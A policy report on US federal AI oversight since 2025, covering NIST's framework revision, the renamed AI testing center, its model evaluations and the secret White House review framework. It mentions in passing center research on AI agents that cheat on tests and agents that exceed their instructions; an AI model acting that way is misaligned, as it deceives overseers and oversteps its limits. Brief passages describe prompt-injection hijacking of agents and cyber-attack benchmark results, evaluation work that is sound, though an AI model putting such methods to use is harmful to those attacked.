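Critics also object that the White House has shown it can dictate the framework's content, however much NIST ends up deleting. Congress and Biden had given NIST instructions too, but they chose subjects for it to work on, and NIST decided what to write after hearing from the public. This time the White House picked subjects to delete from a finished document, for reasons of speech policy. A later president could use the same method to restore misinformation as a subject, or to remove something this administration cares about.

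The critics are right that the White House gave no technical grounds for the deletions, even if the edit turns out to be harmless. It's less clear that NIST has set aside its own judgment, because it hasn't yet shown anyone what it will delete.

### What does the long wait do to users?

The delay has helped companies that built their procedures on AI RMF 1.0 in 2023, because they can still download the same document with the same subcategory numbers. Users have also had plenty of warning that the framework will change, but all they know is which subjects the White House dislikes. NIST hasn't given them the new wording or a date, or said whether MEASURE 2.13 will become MEASURE 2.11. Without those details, a small company that keeps its records in a spreadsheet with a row for each subcategory can't usefully prepare. The critical infrastructure profile has a similar problem, since NIST is extending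 a framework that it has announced it will change.

The wait probably hurts small companies most by delaying updates to the Playbook, which contains the practical suggestions that a company without a safety team needs. The Playbook is also easier to keep up to date than the framework, and in 2023 NIST planned to update it frequently and to work in users' comments twice a year. Now NIST's *Measure*, the Playbook's page on testing, carries a notice that NIST will update the Playbook only after it revises the framework. So advice unrelated to the three politically contentious subjects, such as how to test a newer kind of system, has to wait for the edit about them. The Playbook may then need a longer edit than the framework did. For instance, NIST suggests under the govern function that companies ask whether a model's outputs are consistent with their principles for fostering "public trust and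 equity".

Meanwhile, others are offering guidance of their own. RiskTemplate's *NIST AI RMF 1.1* (2026), a vendor's article from March, has a headline about what is changing in version 1.1. Its opening paragraphs admit that NIST hasn't published a version 1.1, then promise readers a 90-day plan. A large company's lawyers would spot the problem quickly. Someone at a ten-person company who reads only the headline could reasonably conclude that their procedures are out of date and spend a week updating them to match a document that doesn't exist.

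## How has the job of the federal AI testing center changed under its three names?

NIST has not changed the text of its framework, but the Commerce Department has changed the job of NIST's testing center. In June 2025 it narrowed the center's work from AI safety in general to security, and also told it to assess foreign AI and oppose foreign regulation. The autumn 2026 change was almost entirely in wording. By then, leadership and funding were bigger problems for the center. It has had no permanent director since July 2026, and its budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

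### The remits side by side

President Biden's commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, set out the original job in May 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, the AI Safety Institute worked from the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. It aimed to advance that science, spread good safety practices and support the people and institutions working on them. It also aimed to fix practical problems, such as the lack of standard metrics for the most advanced models.

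President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued a new list of six tasks for the center on 3 June 2025, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The center's remits under its second and third names share a column here because they are nearly identical.

| Subject | AI Safety Institute (May 2024) | CAISI (June 2025) and CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
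|---|---|---|
| Advice | Safety practices | Guidelines on measuring and improving security, and help with voluntary standards |
| Testing | Better metrics and methods for advanced models | Unclassified tests for national security risks, focused on "demonstrable" ones |
| Foreign AI | Not among the goals | Assess its abilities and adoption, and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
| Other governments | Cooperate through a network of safety institutes | Guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of US technology, and seek US dominance of standards |
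| Companies | Not among the goals, though the institute worked with them | Act as industry's main contact in the government |
| Federal agencies | Better national coordination on AI safety | Develop and run tests with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |

The biggest loss for a smaller developer is in the first row. If an attacker tricks the ten-person company's tenant assistant into revealing somebody else's rent records, that is a security failure, and the center's guidelines could cover it. A wrong answer to a tenant about eviction involves no attack and no threat to national security. The AI Safety Institute could have written advice about that kind of mistake, but since June 2025 it has been a job for other parts of NIST, such as the staff who maintain the AI RMF.

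Lutnick didn't define "demonstrable risks", but gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. These were already priorities under Biden. The word "demonstrable" could exclude dangers that nobody has yet shown to be real, such as an AI system escaping human control, but the center hasn't read it that narrowly. It has published research on how AI agents cheat on tests, and in October 2026 it helped write the advice on agents that exceed their instructions.

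Much of the center's ordinary work continued. In June 2025, *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*, from the government technology news site FedScoop, judged that the primary role was "more or less the same" and said that the older institute, like the new center, was industry's main contact. The administration had considered keeping "safety" in the name, and in May 2025 Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft press release that gave the center largely the same responsibilities as before.

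Observers disagreed about how much the change mattered. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a continuation of the "core mission under a new name", according to MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In an opinion piece a month later, Carvao (2025) described a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and global competition. Carson's view is more accurate for the testing of American models, because the center kept testing them for many of the same dangers. Carvao's description fits the international work better, since a body set up partly to cooperate with foreign institutes now had instructions to resist foreign rules.

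The center also kept some of its international ties. A NIST news list mentions a publication by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, apparently the old network of safety institutes under a new name. In March 2026 the center still had an agreement with its British counterpart. Britain had made a similar change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the body would no longer focus on bias or disinformation (Fortune, 2025). So a government can choose to focus on security without sharing Trump's politics.

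Lutnick's explanation for the change was weak. He complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". But the institute's standards were voluntary, so they couldn't limit anyone, and he didn't name a test or guideline that had done harm. According to Fortune, he had highly praised NIST, especially its AI work, at his confirmation hearing a few months earlier.

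#### The second renaming

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's web page under its latest name, lists the same six tasks. A line-by-line comparison with the June 2025 statement shows only two changes of substance or vocabulary. The page replaces "AI" with "SI" throughout, in line with the president's order on the term. It also refers to "NIST staff" where Lutnick told the center to work on standards with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

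The second change might reflect a reorganization, because the laboratory does much of NIST's other AI work. But "NIST staff" would still include the laboratory's employees, and the page gives no reason for the edit. Neither change gives a company that follows the center's advice a reason to alter its product, but the company will have to search under three names to find everything the center has published. The page has the new name at the top and "CAISI" in the title of the latest news item.

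A stable remit doesn't guarantee stable priorities. In its March 2026 slides, NIST gave the center five focus areas:

- spreading AI through the US economy;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

The official tasks hadn't changed since June 2025, and the same slides describe tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers, so the center hadn't dropped that work. But someone who read only this list might think the center's main job was to promote trade.

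### Who has been in charge?

The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, about two weeks after Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported that she had held the post for a year and that her departure left the institute's direction open. Later that month, some feared that the administration would gut the institute. Axios reported in May that it had narrowly escaped major cuts by DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting initiative.

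In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing his hiring paperwork. The trade publication MeriTalk relayed a more specific explanation from the Washington Post, that Burns had to resign after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

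The center tests leading developers' models, so there is a reasonable case for not giving the job to someone who used to work for one of them. That case would also apply to Burns's time at OpenAI, but the Post's account, as MeriTalk relayed it, concerns only Anthropic. If the account is right, the White House was already involved in choosing the center's staff six months before the reports of closer ties that autumn.

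His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and had most recently worked at MITRE, a technical research nonprofit. He resigned on 20 July 2026, after three months. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason, but Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported that a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary.

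Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST only three weeks earlier, then took over as acting director of the center. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Sixteen weeks later it still hadn't, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News.

The turnover makes long projects harder. A guideline can take a year or more to go from first draft to final version, and a developer who commented on the draft might find that the director who wanted it has left. The turnover doesn't prove that the center's technical work got worse, because directors don't run most tests themselves and the center signed important agreements during Fall's short stay.

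### What does $10 million buy?

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth as much as its British counterpart, according to ABC News. The British center therefore receives roughly $80 million, though Britain has far fewer leading AI developers. If a technical specialist costs $250,000 a year including benefits and office space (a guess, and probably low for this field), the American center's whole budget would pay for 40 specialists and leave nothing for computing.

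The center can study the strongest models, check Chinese ones, write guidelines or help federal agencies buy AI, but doing more of one probably means doing less of another. It's hard to argue that advising small companies should take priority over testing models for biological weapons risks.

In 2025 the administration proposed cutting NIST's overall budget, but Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that it also proposed maintaining funding for AI research. Carson said the challenge for Congress was to give the center enough resources and authority. OpenAI, which has its own models tested there, later asked policymakers for more money and support for the center too, which suggests that it doesn't regard the center as a burden.

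### Who has a testing agreement?

The center can't force anyone to hand over a model, so it depends on voluntary agreements. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the agreements gave it access to the companies' major new models before and after release.

On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The center also renegotiated its earlier agreements to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. NIST didn't say which terms changed. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including evaluations of models the public had never seen.

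A developer typically gives the center early access to a model, often with its safeguards reduced or removed. Testers need to find out what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, because a model that refuses to help make a pathogen may still be able to. The developer also waives its terms of service so that testers can try to break the safeguards. Specialists from other agencies may take part through a taskforce that the center chairs, which includes the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. Some of the testing can happen in classified settings. The center then shares its results confidentially with the developer, which can use them to improve the safeguards.

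That makes five developers with announced agreements. Neither set includes Meta, Amazon or any small company. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have no announced agreements either, but the center can test their open models without permission because anybody can download them.

The center's remit sets no minimum size for partners, but its agreements are designed around models that might threaten national security, and it doesn't have the resources to examine thousands of ordinary products. NIST also lists agreements with research groups such as METR and RAND that give the center access to private benchmarks and let it share improved ones. Another agreement, with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, is for evaluating AI that agencies might buy. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites outsiders to apply for federal jobs,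 guest research posts and nonprofit collaborations, but offers little to a company with a product to ship.

The tenant company may still benefit indirectly. Suppose it builds its assistant on a model from one of the five developers, and the center's testers find a way for attackers to take control of the model. The developer may fix the flaw before release, which would give the tenant company a safer model. But because the results are confidential, the company won't know that the flaw existed or whether the fix fully worked. It would have to rely on what the center publishes, and the center has reportedly stopped publishing its test reports.

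### What happened to the research consortium?

The consortium is the easiest way for a smaller organization to take part in this work. NIST announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium, so that companies, universities and others could work together on methods for measuring AI. It started with about 200 members and grew to about 280. Each member signs a research agreement with NIST.

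In early March 2025, NIST sent members a new agreement, according to a Wired report reproduced in EMEA Tribune's *Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove ‘Ideological Bias’*. The agreement no longer mentioned "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills expected of members. It also dropped the development of tools for tracing where content came from and labeling synthetic content, and asked members to prioritize "reducing ideological bias" instead. The earlier agreement had encouraged work on finding and fixing discriminatory behavior in models.

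Biometric Update, a trade publication, went further and stated that NIST told scientists to remove all references to these three subjects from their objectives. Wired described a change in what the agreement asked members to contribute, which is narrower than banning a subject from their research.

It is hard to tell how much difference the new terms made, because NIST had published so little about the consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that the agency hadn't shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. A small company outside the consortium couldn't have seen which projects, if any, stopped in March 2025.

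#### The 2026 relaunch

On 29 May 2026, NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and invited new members. It now focuses on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. But NIST's descriptions of the six planned task groups are more technical than this focus suggests. One group will draft standards for testing whether a system meets its requirements. Another will write templates for documenting datasets, models and tests. A company with no safety staff could probably use these templates as they are. NIST is also restarting a group on chemical and biological security, and the others will work on evaluation methods and tools for assessing AI's risks and effects.

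The remaining group, whose name begins with "Bias Effects", will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. It will work with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, to make language models safe to use in intelligence analysis. The inclusion of misinformation is surprising because it is one of the three subjects that the White House told NIST to take out of the AI RMF. NIST evidently can still treat misinformation as a technical problem when the user is a government analyst.

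Any organization with something to contribute, including a foreign one, can apply to join NIST's AI Consortium, but individuals can't. The *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, sets no application deadline and says work was expected to resume "in earnest" that August. Existing members had to sign an amendment. Every employee who contributes, even briefly, must be named in the organization's agreement. For a company of ten people, the main burden is likely to be the time spent in meetings.

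The amendment also restricts what members can say in public about the consortium. They may only use one approved statement and repost NIST's own announcements. NIST wants to review and clear drafts of any op-eds or other outside articles in advance.

NIST has an understandable reason for some of this. A startup might advertise its membership as proof that the government had approved its product, and the approved statement says that NIST doesn't evaluate or endorse products through the consortium. But the rule also covers criticism. A member that thought a task group was dropping a useful test for political reasons couldn't freely warn the small companies waiting to use it.

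### Does the center now answer to the White House?

The Associated Press reported in November 2026, in a story carried by ABC News, that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story cited two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. It doesn't identify the office or describe what the center's officials would report. The White House didn't respond to specific questions about the center.

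The report calls the center an independent division of the Commerce Department, but that independence was always limited because NIST is part of a cabinet department. The formal arrangement still puts some distance between the testers and the president's advisers, since a White House adviser who disliked a test result would have to go through NIST, which depends on its reputation for accurate measurement. The informal arrangement would remove that distance because the adviser could call the tester directly.

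Critics fear that the White House could politicize decisions on subjects from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials might change or play down findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to carry out policy.

Others think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The argument has some merit. The center was obscure in early 2025 and still nearly suffered major cuts. The White House also has a use for people who can test models. In September 2026 Trump asked the leading developers to police themselves under a voluntary pact, but his administration hasn't said how it will check that they do. The three senior officials who were reportedly leaving the center for the White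 House in October might help with those checks, although their departure would shrink the center's already small staff.

So far there is more evidence of White House influence over the center than of extra funds. The Post's account of Burns's removal, if correct, shows the White House overruling Commerce on who should run it. The Associated Press didn't report that anyone had altered a finding, and it gave the budget as $10 million without mentioning an increase. Even a bigger budget might do little for smaller developers if the center spent it on confidential tests for the White House.

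An informal arrangement is hard for outsiders to judge because it may leave no written record. When Lutnick changed the center's job in 2025, anyone could read the new list of tasks and compare it with the old goals. But a small company can't look up who in the White House sees a test result first, or whether that person can ask for changes.

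## Which federal test results and testing rules can the public still read?

In early December 2026, the public could still read the center's evaluations of Chinese AI models, including two that it published after officials had reportedly told it to stop. The center doesn't appear to have published a full evaluation of an American model since December 2024. The White House has written rules for examining the most advanced models before release, but it has shown them only to companies it invited.

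### What Executive Order 14409 says

Those rules come from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 and the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to build a classified process for measuring AI models' advanced cyber abilities. They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers for examining the strongest models early. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

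Under the framework, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still building counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days;
- help the government choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly to protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer releases the model to its trusted partners, so the public might wait longer. News reports often describe them as the last month before public release. The order makes 30 days the maximum and sets no minimum. An earlier draft reportedly called for 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

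Trump doesn't mention the center in the order. The three lead agencies must consult NIST's director, but the NSA's director doesn't have to consult NIST about which models to cover. People told the Wall Street Journal, in a report relayed by Gizmodo, that some officials thought the order gave a new group work the center was already doing. The overlap is only partial, because the classified process covers cyber abilities, while the center also tests for chemical and biological dangers. Nothing in the order takes that work away or makes it secret.

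#### Is the review compulsory?

Trump states in the order that nothing in its section on testing authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer that declines to take part in the review breaks no rule in the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. Contrary to the order, some critics describe the review as a system of government approval. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, writes that Trump is regulating AI through a framework for deciding which models developers can release.

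The critics have a stronger argument that developers may feel pressure to volunteer. Trump's disclaimer limits only what that section authorizes, and the government has other powers. In June it effectively took two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company on security before making them available, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. A developer that saw this might reasonably decide that volunteering is safer. But the pressure applies to the few companies whose models worry the government, and a ten-person company adapting someone else's model is unlikely to be one of them.

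### The reported order to stop publishing

In June 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its reports on AI models. The Journal relied at least partly on unnamed sources. Gizmodo reported that one of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The halt was to last until the government had put the new order into effect, according to a 9 June tracker entry from The Standing, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

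According to the same entry, the center had already published more than 40 evaluations. It has published far fewer, and the claim is probably a misreading of NIST's figure from May, which was for completed evaluations.

No official appears to have publicly confirmed the instruction or given a reason for it, but members of both parties in Congress took the reports seriously. On 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let the center publish its research "to the extent possible". His office reproduced the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

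On 13 August, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, sent Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick questions and requested answers by 1 September. Khanna (2026) asked why the center had been unable to publish its assessments, and how Commerce would measure the risks of Chinese models while the center had no permanent director. He also asked about the removal of documents on the center's testing agreements. A government web page about the agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI had disappeared in May without explanation, according to *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, a Reuters story published by ARY News.

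### What the center has published

The table lists the evaluations of particular models that the center appears to have published.

| Date | Model | Country | Open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | United States | No |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | United States | No |
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | Yes |
| November 2025 (date of testing) | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | China | Yes |
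| April 2026 (date of testing) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | Yes |
| 17 July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | China | Yes |
| 23 July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 | China | Yes, planned for 27 July |

The center and its British counterpart ran both 2024 evaluations under President Biden. Since then, the center has published evaluations only of Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. So the reported halt can't have ended the public record on American models, which had stopped about a year and a half earlier.

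Every Chinese model in the table is also open, which makes the pattern harder to interpret. The center may publish on Chinese models because the White House asked it to in the AI Action Plan. It may also find open models easier to write about, because it can download them without signing a confidentiality agreement. An evaluation of an open American model would help separate these explanations, but the center doesn't appear to have published one.

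#### Why did two reports appear after the halt?

The center finished testing GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published the results nine days later. The Kimi K3 assessment followed within a week. Both came out more than a month after the Journal's report, so the halt can't have been a complete and lasting ban.

It also doesn't fit the idea that the center had to wait for the new testing system, which wasn't due until 1 August. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials made exceptions for Chinese ones. Officials may also have relented after Budd's letter, which praised the center's work on Chinese models in particular. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. The center updated the Kimi K3 page on 12 August but doesn't appear to have published a new evaluation since. The halt may have resumed, or the center may have had other work.

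#### How much do the two reports tell a reader?

The published test results are fairly detailed. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model when Z.ai released it in June. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and its safeguards didn't stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks, but it seemed to resist hijacking better than other Chinese open models. In a hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its owner doesn't want.

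Kimi K3's results are more specific. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers gave the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome and asked it to exploit them. They also asked models to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
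|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws: took full control | Not stated in the text | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Network attack: average step reached | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no defenders and that setting off an alarm carried no penalty. They also noted that Kimi K3's overall cyber score was less certain than the other models' scores because it came from a single benchmark.

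Khanna also complained, citing press reports, that the center had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship from its evaluations of Chinese models. Its September 2025 report on DeepSeek included such results, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. The key findings on GLM-5.2 don't include any, and the Kimi K3 assessment covers only cyber abilities.

The testers wrote that they could run only a selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how it was hosted, which explains that omission. It's less clear what happened with GLM-5.2. Khanna accuses the center of refusing to publish findings, but it may not have run the tests. Either way, a company considering a Chinese model gets less information about censorship than it would have in 2025, even though the White House specifically asked for that research.

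### The unpublished framework

A White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the agencies finished the voluntary framework by their 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went over the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies, according to Forlini. Three people familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) that the White House had no plan to show it to anyone else.

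Trump's order didn't require this secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, though it doesn't require anyone to publish the framework either. The official acknowledged the distinction and told Axios that the administration wouldn't necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone.

The White House planned to exempt lower-cost open models from its AI vetting, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). A small company that releases its own open model is therefore probably exempt. But the company can't look up what counts as lower-cost or open, and the ability threshold for covered models is classified.

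On 1 September, the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued four government bodies to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the review (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. On 15 September, Marcus wrote that the government had handed over 132 pages of records, nearly all redacted. The readable parts showed little except that Kratsios and one other White House technology official had been involved. Protect Democracy said it would keep pressing for the framework in court. The White House doesn't appear to have released it since.

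### Should the tests be secret?

There are good reasons to keep some test results secret. If the center found that a particular commercial model could break into most company networks, and described the prompts that got past its safeguards, criminals would know which model to use and what to type. Publishing test questions can also ruin a test, because developers may train their models on the answers, deliberately or by accident. And a developer might be less willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards removed if the government planned to publish whatever it found. Even Budd, who wants the center to publish more, stresses the danger of foreign adversaries stealing or sabotaging American technology.

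These reasons justify withholding attack methods and test questions, but not every result. The Kimi K3 assessment gives scores and explains their limits without describing how to carry out an attack. The case for withholding the whole framework is even weaker. The government might need to redact how it protects a developer's model from theft, but an attacker gains almost nothing from learning how a company requests a review or how long the review takes.

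The fear of helping attackers also doesn't explain the center's choice of models very well. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards, so a weakness that the center reveals may stay exploitable for years. The developer of a closed model can fix a weakness before the center publishes it. If helping attackers were the main concern, the center would have more reason to withhold its Chinese results than its American ones. The best reply is that American models are much better at cyberattacks, as the Kimi K3 comparison shows, so details about them are more dangerous. That's a reasonable argument for withholding reports on the newest models, but it doesn't explain the lack of reports on older ones.

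The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders can't learn from secret tests or find mistakes in them. Readers of the Kimi K3 assessment can see that the overall score depends on 41 tasks and treat it with suitable caution, which outsiders couldn't do if the result were classified. Senator Ted Budd's office argues that open findings help later researchers, and that the center's work on DeepSeek's security weaknesses helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Published results would also help outsiders judge whether the six leading developers are keeping to the separate voluntary safety accord they reached with the White House in September 2026.

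Secret rules also raise concerns about fairness. Forlini reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision to withhold the framework "baffling" and objected to secret rules for such an important technology. Protect Democracy argues that the administration has played companies off against one another before and hasn't earned the public's trust. There's no public evidence that officials have used this framework to favor anyone, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if they had.

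Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy also favors big companies commercially, because they know the rules, while the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The headline's claim that the companies that have read the rules "are the big ones" is slightly overstated, since some smaller companies reportedly attended the August meeting. But a company that wasn't invited has no obvious way to learn the rules.

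### What does a developer without an agreement lose?

Suppose the ten-person company with the tenant assistant is choosing between GLM-5.2, which it could run itself, and a closed American model. Hijacking is a danger for this product because a tenant could upload a letter containing hidden instructions to reveal a neighbor's records. The company can read the center's findings on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. If the center has tested the American model for this, only the developer has the results. For that model, the company has to rely on the developer's claims or run its own tests.

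The reported halt probably made little difference to this company. According to the Congressional Research Service, NIST's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI never provided for public transparency about testing, so small developers weren't getting regular reports on American models before June 2026 either.

A somewhat larger company that trains its own models would lose more. For example, a 60-person company with a closed model that is unusually good at finding software flaws couldn't tell from public documents whether the model is near the threshold for review. It could ask the government, since the order doesn't restrict the framework to large developers. But it would be asking without having read the rules on confidentiality and intellectual property, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had a chance to comment on a draft. It also couldn't run the government's classified tests on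 its model before asking.

The order includes some help for smaller organizations. CISA is to make it easier for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, to get cybersecurity tools, in some cases including covered frontier models. A new clearinghouse led by the Treasury will look for software flaws and coordinate the distribution of fixes, which could benefit anyone who uses the software. But the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money to run the clearinghouse in 2027.

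Developers can also reuse some of the methods the center has made public. The browser test that the center and its British counterpart gave Kimi K3 is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. The 60-person company could run it on its own model without an agreement with the government and compare the score with Kimi K3's 32% and GLM-5.2's 24%.

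## What technical guidance has NIST gone on issuing, and for whom?

NIST has kept publishing AI guidance throughout President Trump's second term, with at least 13 documents since January 2025, all on security, incidents or measurement. None is mainly about a social harm such as discrimination or misinformation. Several would suit a small team, but the most practical of those are still drafts. Since late September 2026, NIST has had to call AI "super intelligence", which makes new guidance harder to find but doesn't change which systems it covers.

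### The record since January 2025

The table leaves out concept notes, requests for information and outlines that NIST is preparing for outside standards bodies. Where NIST hasn't clearly said who a document is for, the last column lists the readers its subject seems to suit.

| Date | Document | Status | Subject | Intended readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI 100-2 | Final | Terms for attacks on AI and defenses against them | People who build, run or assess AI |
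| June 2025 | IR 8579 | Draft | Lessons from NIST's own chatbot | Teams building chatbots |
| November 2025 | AI 700-2 | Final | ARIA, a program for testing AI's effects on people | Evaluators |
| 16 December 2025 | IR 8596, the Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft | Cybersecurity risks and uses of AI | Organizations adopting AI |
| January 2026 | Control overlays for AI | Draft outline | Security controls for particular uses of AI | Security staff |
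| 30 January 2026 | AI 800-2 | Draft | Running automated benchmarks | Technical staff who evaluate AI |
| 17 February 2026 | AI 800-3 | Final | Statistics for benchmark results | Evaluators, developers and buyers |
| By 27 March 2026 | AI 800-4 | Apparently final | Monitoring AI after release | Organizations running AI |
| 7 August 2026 | AI 200-2 | Draft | Designing an evaluation | Evaluators and readers of their reports |
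| October 2026 | Key practices for incidents | Version 1.0 | AI agents that exceed their instructions | Organizations training or evaluating highly capable agents |
| By 2 November 2026 | IR 8621 | Final | Findings of a workshop on AI incidents | Developers, deployers and users |
| 9 November 2026 | SP 2400-102 | Draft | Attacks on AI, especially agents | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI |
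| 24 November 2026 | SP 2400-801 | Draft | Measuring how much AI adds to people's abilities | Evaluators |

NIST has been fairly good at giving notice. It allowed between 39 and 90 days for comments on the five drafts with a known opening date and deadline, but it hasn't offered a draft of its revised AI RMF.

NIST has been slower to finish guidance, and doesn't appear to have completed any of the five drafts it issued before October 2026. Comments on the Cyber AI Profile closed in January, but in mid-2026 NCCoE's *Artificial Intelligence*, a project list from NIST's cybersecurity center, still listed the profile under "Reviewing Comments". A company can use a draft right away, but may have to redo some of the work when the final version comes out.

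### AI 800-2: how to run a benchmark

An automated benchmark gives a model a fixed set of tasks and uses software, often another language model, to score the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents the AI 800-2 draft as advice for technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI, and at outside evaluators. NIST suggests that these tests may be especially useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources. The draft also reflects the center's experience of testing leading American models, so small companies get some benefit from testing they didn't do themselves.

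The draft's three sections cover choosing what to measure, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. Suppose the ten-person company with the tenant assistant wants to choose between two underlying models. The details below are invented, but the steps follow NIST's order.

First, the company writes down its question, which is how often the assistant correctly answers tenants in the three states it serves. It then writes 200 questions of its own and pays a housing lawyer to check the answers, because a public benchmark made from bar exam questions would be easy to run but would measure something else.

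It then gives both models the same instructions, documents and settings, and records the exact version of each. If a third model does the grading, a person checks a sample of the grades. Agents need more care because scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools), budgets and stopping conditions can change the result a lot. For example, an agent with 50 attempts at a task will usually beat the same agent with five. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) discusses the draft's treatment of all three factors.

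Finally, the company interprets the scores. Say one model gets 176 questions right (88%) and the other 168 (84%). If the company treats the two runs as independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 6.8 percentage points. The four-point lead could easily be luck, so the company might reasonably pick the cheaper model instead of paying more for one that may be no better.

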